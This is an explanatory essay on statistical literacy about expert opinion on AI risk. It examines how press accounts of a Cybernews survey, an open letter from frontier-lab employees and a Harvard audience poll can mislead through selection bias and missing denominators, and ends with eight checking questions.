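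Three articles reported the same 102 people's answers differently. Playtech's headline said that almost 40% want to slow development. A subheading in Alliancy's French article, *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*, said that more than one researcher in two wants to ease off. In *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, Sandle (2026) wrote that more than half of those questioned favour "slowing or stopping" frontier development. Playtech's figure is correct but leaves out the 16 people who wanted to go further than slowing down. The other two articles include them, which gives 56 of 102, or 55%. Sandle's "stopping" is too strong for a temporary pause, but he limits his claim to "those questioned", which Alliancy's subheading does not do.

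Even in a random sample of 102 people, a 55% majority would have a margin of sampling error of almost ten points either way. The tipping ratio is 56/46, or about 1.2, so the majority would disappear if researchers who want to slow down were about 20% more likely to take part than the rest. They may well have been. Alliancy links the survey to the tensions that followed Jacob Coxon's public resignation from Anthropic a few weeks earlier, which gave people with strong feelings about the pace of AI good reason to take part.

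The respondents had all published or contributed to papers on AI or machine learning, including preprints. Neither Playtech nor Alliancy reports how many researchers Cybernews invited or how it found them, so their readers can't tell how much selection bias was possible.

Sandle also suggests that unease about the pace of AI is no longer confined to a small group of safety campaigners. To support that, Cybernews would have to show the results without the safety researchers in the sample. Playtech lists alignment among the participants' fields but doesn't give the number of alignment researchers. If there were 20, and 16 of them wanted to slow down or pause, then 40 of the other 82 respondents (49%) did, which is just short of a majority. The headline would then have to change, although there would still be plenty of unease outside the safety field.

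Comparisons of this sample with larger surveys are mixed. Alliancy reports that more than four in ten respondents gave at least a 10% chance to a catastrophe caused by AI this century, which is close to what ESPAI found with a narrower definition of disaster. The Cybernews respondents look more cautious about the pace of development than those in the University College London survey, where about 40% opposed developing AI as quickly as possible. The two questions differ, though, and many researchers may have changed their minds in the two eventful years since 2024. If neither explained any of the gap, cautious researchers would have to be about 1.8 times as likely as other researchers to end up in the Cybernews sample.

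A single article can drop a condition that was in the survey question. Alliancy's article opens with the claim that nearly two thirds of respondents find it plausible that AI will become a major threat to humanity within five years. According to Playtech, the question was about AI systems capable of improving themselves, and 30.4% found such a threat very plausible and 33.3% somewhat plausible. Someone could agree that a self-improving system would be dangerous and still doubt that anyone will build one by 2031. In the same survey, 48.5% expected AI to be fairly or very good for humanity in the long run and 29.1% expected it to be bad, so the same results could have supported an optimistic headline.

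### Letters and warnings have no denominator

Cybernews at least asked everyone the same questions and counted the different answers, whereas an open letter records only one answer. In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that had 1,171 signatories about a day after its launch, including Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

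The signatories didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. Hsiao (2026), in *AI researchers urge international safeguards*, made this clear by describing a framework that could slow development if risks outpace human oversight. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, had "AI slowdown plan" in the headline, though her first sentence said the tools were for use "if it ever becomes necessary". The reported number of signatories also varies, from more than 1,100 to more than 1,200. The total depends partly on how long the letter has been open for signing and how hard its organisers promote it.

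The letter's organisers don't say how many people they asked. If 10,000 employees were eligible, the signatories would be 12% of them, and the share who agree with the statement could be anything from 12% to nearly 100%. People who didn't sign may disagree, but they may also have missed the letter, worried about their employer's reaction, or wanted something stronger. People do sometimes stay out because they object. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI, read the questions in the 2023 ESPAI and declined to take part because he objected to their perspective. But it took a reporter to find that out, and counting everyone who doesn't sign as an objector would be as wrong as counting them all as supporters.

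Comparing companies by their number of signatories would partly measure how safe people feel about signing, since an employee takes less of a risk when the chief executive has already signed. A signature also doesn't show how worried someone is. Leo Gao of OpenAI commented that the world is in a "deadly race", while Laura Weidinger of Google wrote more mildly that people should be intentional about introducing AI if it is going to be as transformational as electricity. Only 76 comments accompanied the 1,171 signatures, so a journalist who quotes them is drawing on a small, self-selected part of a group that was already self-selected.

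The letter is still strong evidence that many people inside these companies, including some who run them, want governments to prepare for a slowdown, because showing that people hold a view doesn't require knowing what share of the group holds it.

A single counterexample is enough to refute the claim that no serious researcher is worried about extinction. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, has put the chance at 10% to 20%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). In 2024, 51% of the 1,489 published researchers who answered a survey question, or about 760 people, gave at least a 10% chance to an extinction-level outcome. Selection bias doesn't weaken this refutation, because those 760 people would still be counterexamples even if none of the researchers who ignored the survey email were worried.

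Someone who claims that no serious researcher is worried can still dismiss any worried researcher as unserious. But if worry itself is what makes a researcher unserious, no evidence could count against the claim, and it is no longer about researchers. The weaker claim that few researchers are worried is reasonable to investigate, but it needs a denominator. The opposite claim, that everyone who understands AI is afraid of it, is also false, since about 140 respondents to the 2022 ESPAI gave an extremely bad outcome no chance.

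### An audience drawn by a title

In March 2026, Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. The physicist Greg Kestin moderated and raised counterarguments. The two surveyed the audience before and after the event, and Kestin and Soares (2026) report in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* that about 180 people came and 89 completed both surveys. The median answer for the probability of extinction or similar disempowerment if AI companies carry on largely unimpeded rose from the 40–60% range before the event to the 60–80% range after it.

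The comparable median in the 2023 ESPAI was 5%. Kestin and Soares say self-selection is a likely reason for the difference, since people chose to attend an event with a provocative title. They also point to the condition they added about unimpeded companies, the answer ranges they offered and the time between the surveys.

One of their questions gives a rough idea of how strong this selection could be. Before the talk, 93% of the 89 agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In earlier polls, 70% of US voters (in 2023) and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates (in 2024) agreed with the same sentence. If opinion hadn't changed since then, people who agreed would have to be about six times as likely as others to end up in this sample, compared with the voters, or 20 times as likely, compared with the undergraduates. Both figures are crude, because opinion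 probably had changed and only four of the 89 were undergraduates. Even so, they are far above the ratio of 1.5 that seemed a reasonable limit for a vague email about progress in AI.

The change during the evening is more trustworthy than the starting level, because it compares each person's answers before and after. Estimates rose by six points on average. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and if none of them had changed their estimates, the average rise would still be about four points. But this describes how people who came to hear Soares reacted to him, and they may have felt some pressure to agree.

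The word "Harvard" could easily mislead, because only 25 of the 89 people were affiliated with academia, and only eight of those were faculty members or academic researchers. Ten people rated their own familiarity with the arguments as expert level. Two of them lowered their estimate and none raised it, which Kestin and Soares rightly treat as weak evidence. A headline saying that experts were less worried after hearing the case for AI doom would be based on those two people.

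### Eight questions to ask

A reader can check most claims about expert opinion with eight questions. The answers here are for the Cybernews survey and the claim that most AI researchers want to slow or pause frontier development.

| Question | Cybernews survey |
|---|---|
| Whose views does the claim describe? | "AI researchers", with no limits on country, employer or speciality |
| What list did the invited people come from? | Unclear; all had published or contributed to AI papers, including preprints |
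| How many people were invited? | Neither Playtech nor Alliancy gives a number, so there is no response rate |
| How many answered this particular question? | 102, judging by the percentages |
| Who recruited them, and did the invitation reveal the topic? | Cybernews, a news site; the press accounts don't describe the invitation |
| Who ended up in the sample? | 44% from Europe, 26% from Asia and 21% from North America; no figures for employers or safety researchers |
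| Do the results hold within subgroups? | The press accounts give no breakdown |
| What is the tipping ratio? | 1.2 |

A reader who can't find the second and third answers in the table has no grounds for extending the result beyond the people who replied, and the last answer shows how small a change would eliminate the majority. A missing answer isn't evidence of bias, though. Cybernews may have drawn its researchers at random from a good list, which would weaken most of these doubts.

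The fourth question needs the most care. The number at the top of an article is usually the number of participants, which can be far larger than the number who answered the question in the headline, as with Harari's 700 academics. When the two differ, it is worth finding out whether people skipped the question or, as in Sundin's case, the organisers gave it only to a random subset.

An accurate headline for the Cybernews survey would be "56 of 102 AI researchers in survey want to slow or pause frontier AI". It is about as long as the original headlines, and it uses counts because readers could take "55% of AI researchers" to describe the whole profession. The article's first paragraph could add that nearly half of the respondents expect AI to be good for humanity, and that the survey may not represent other researchers.

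To justify a headline beginning "Most AI researchers", Cybernews would need a sampling frame that covers the field and a larger majority. A 60% majority would be just enough if researchers who held the view were 1.5 times as likely to respond as those who didn't. With only about a hundred answers, the majority would have to be close to 70% to allow for random sampling error as well.
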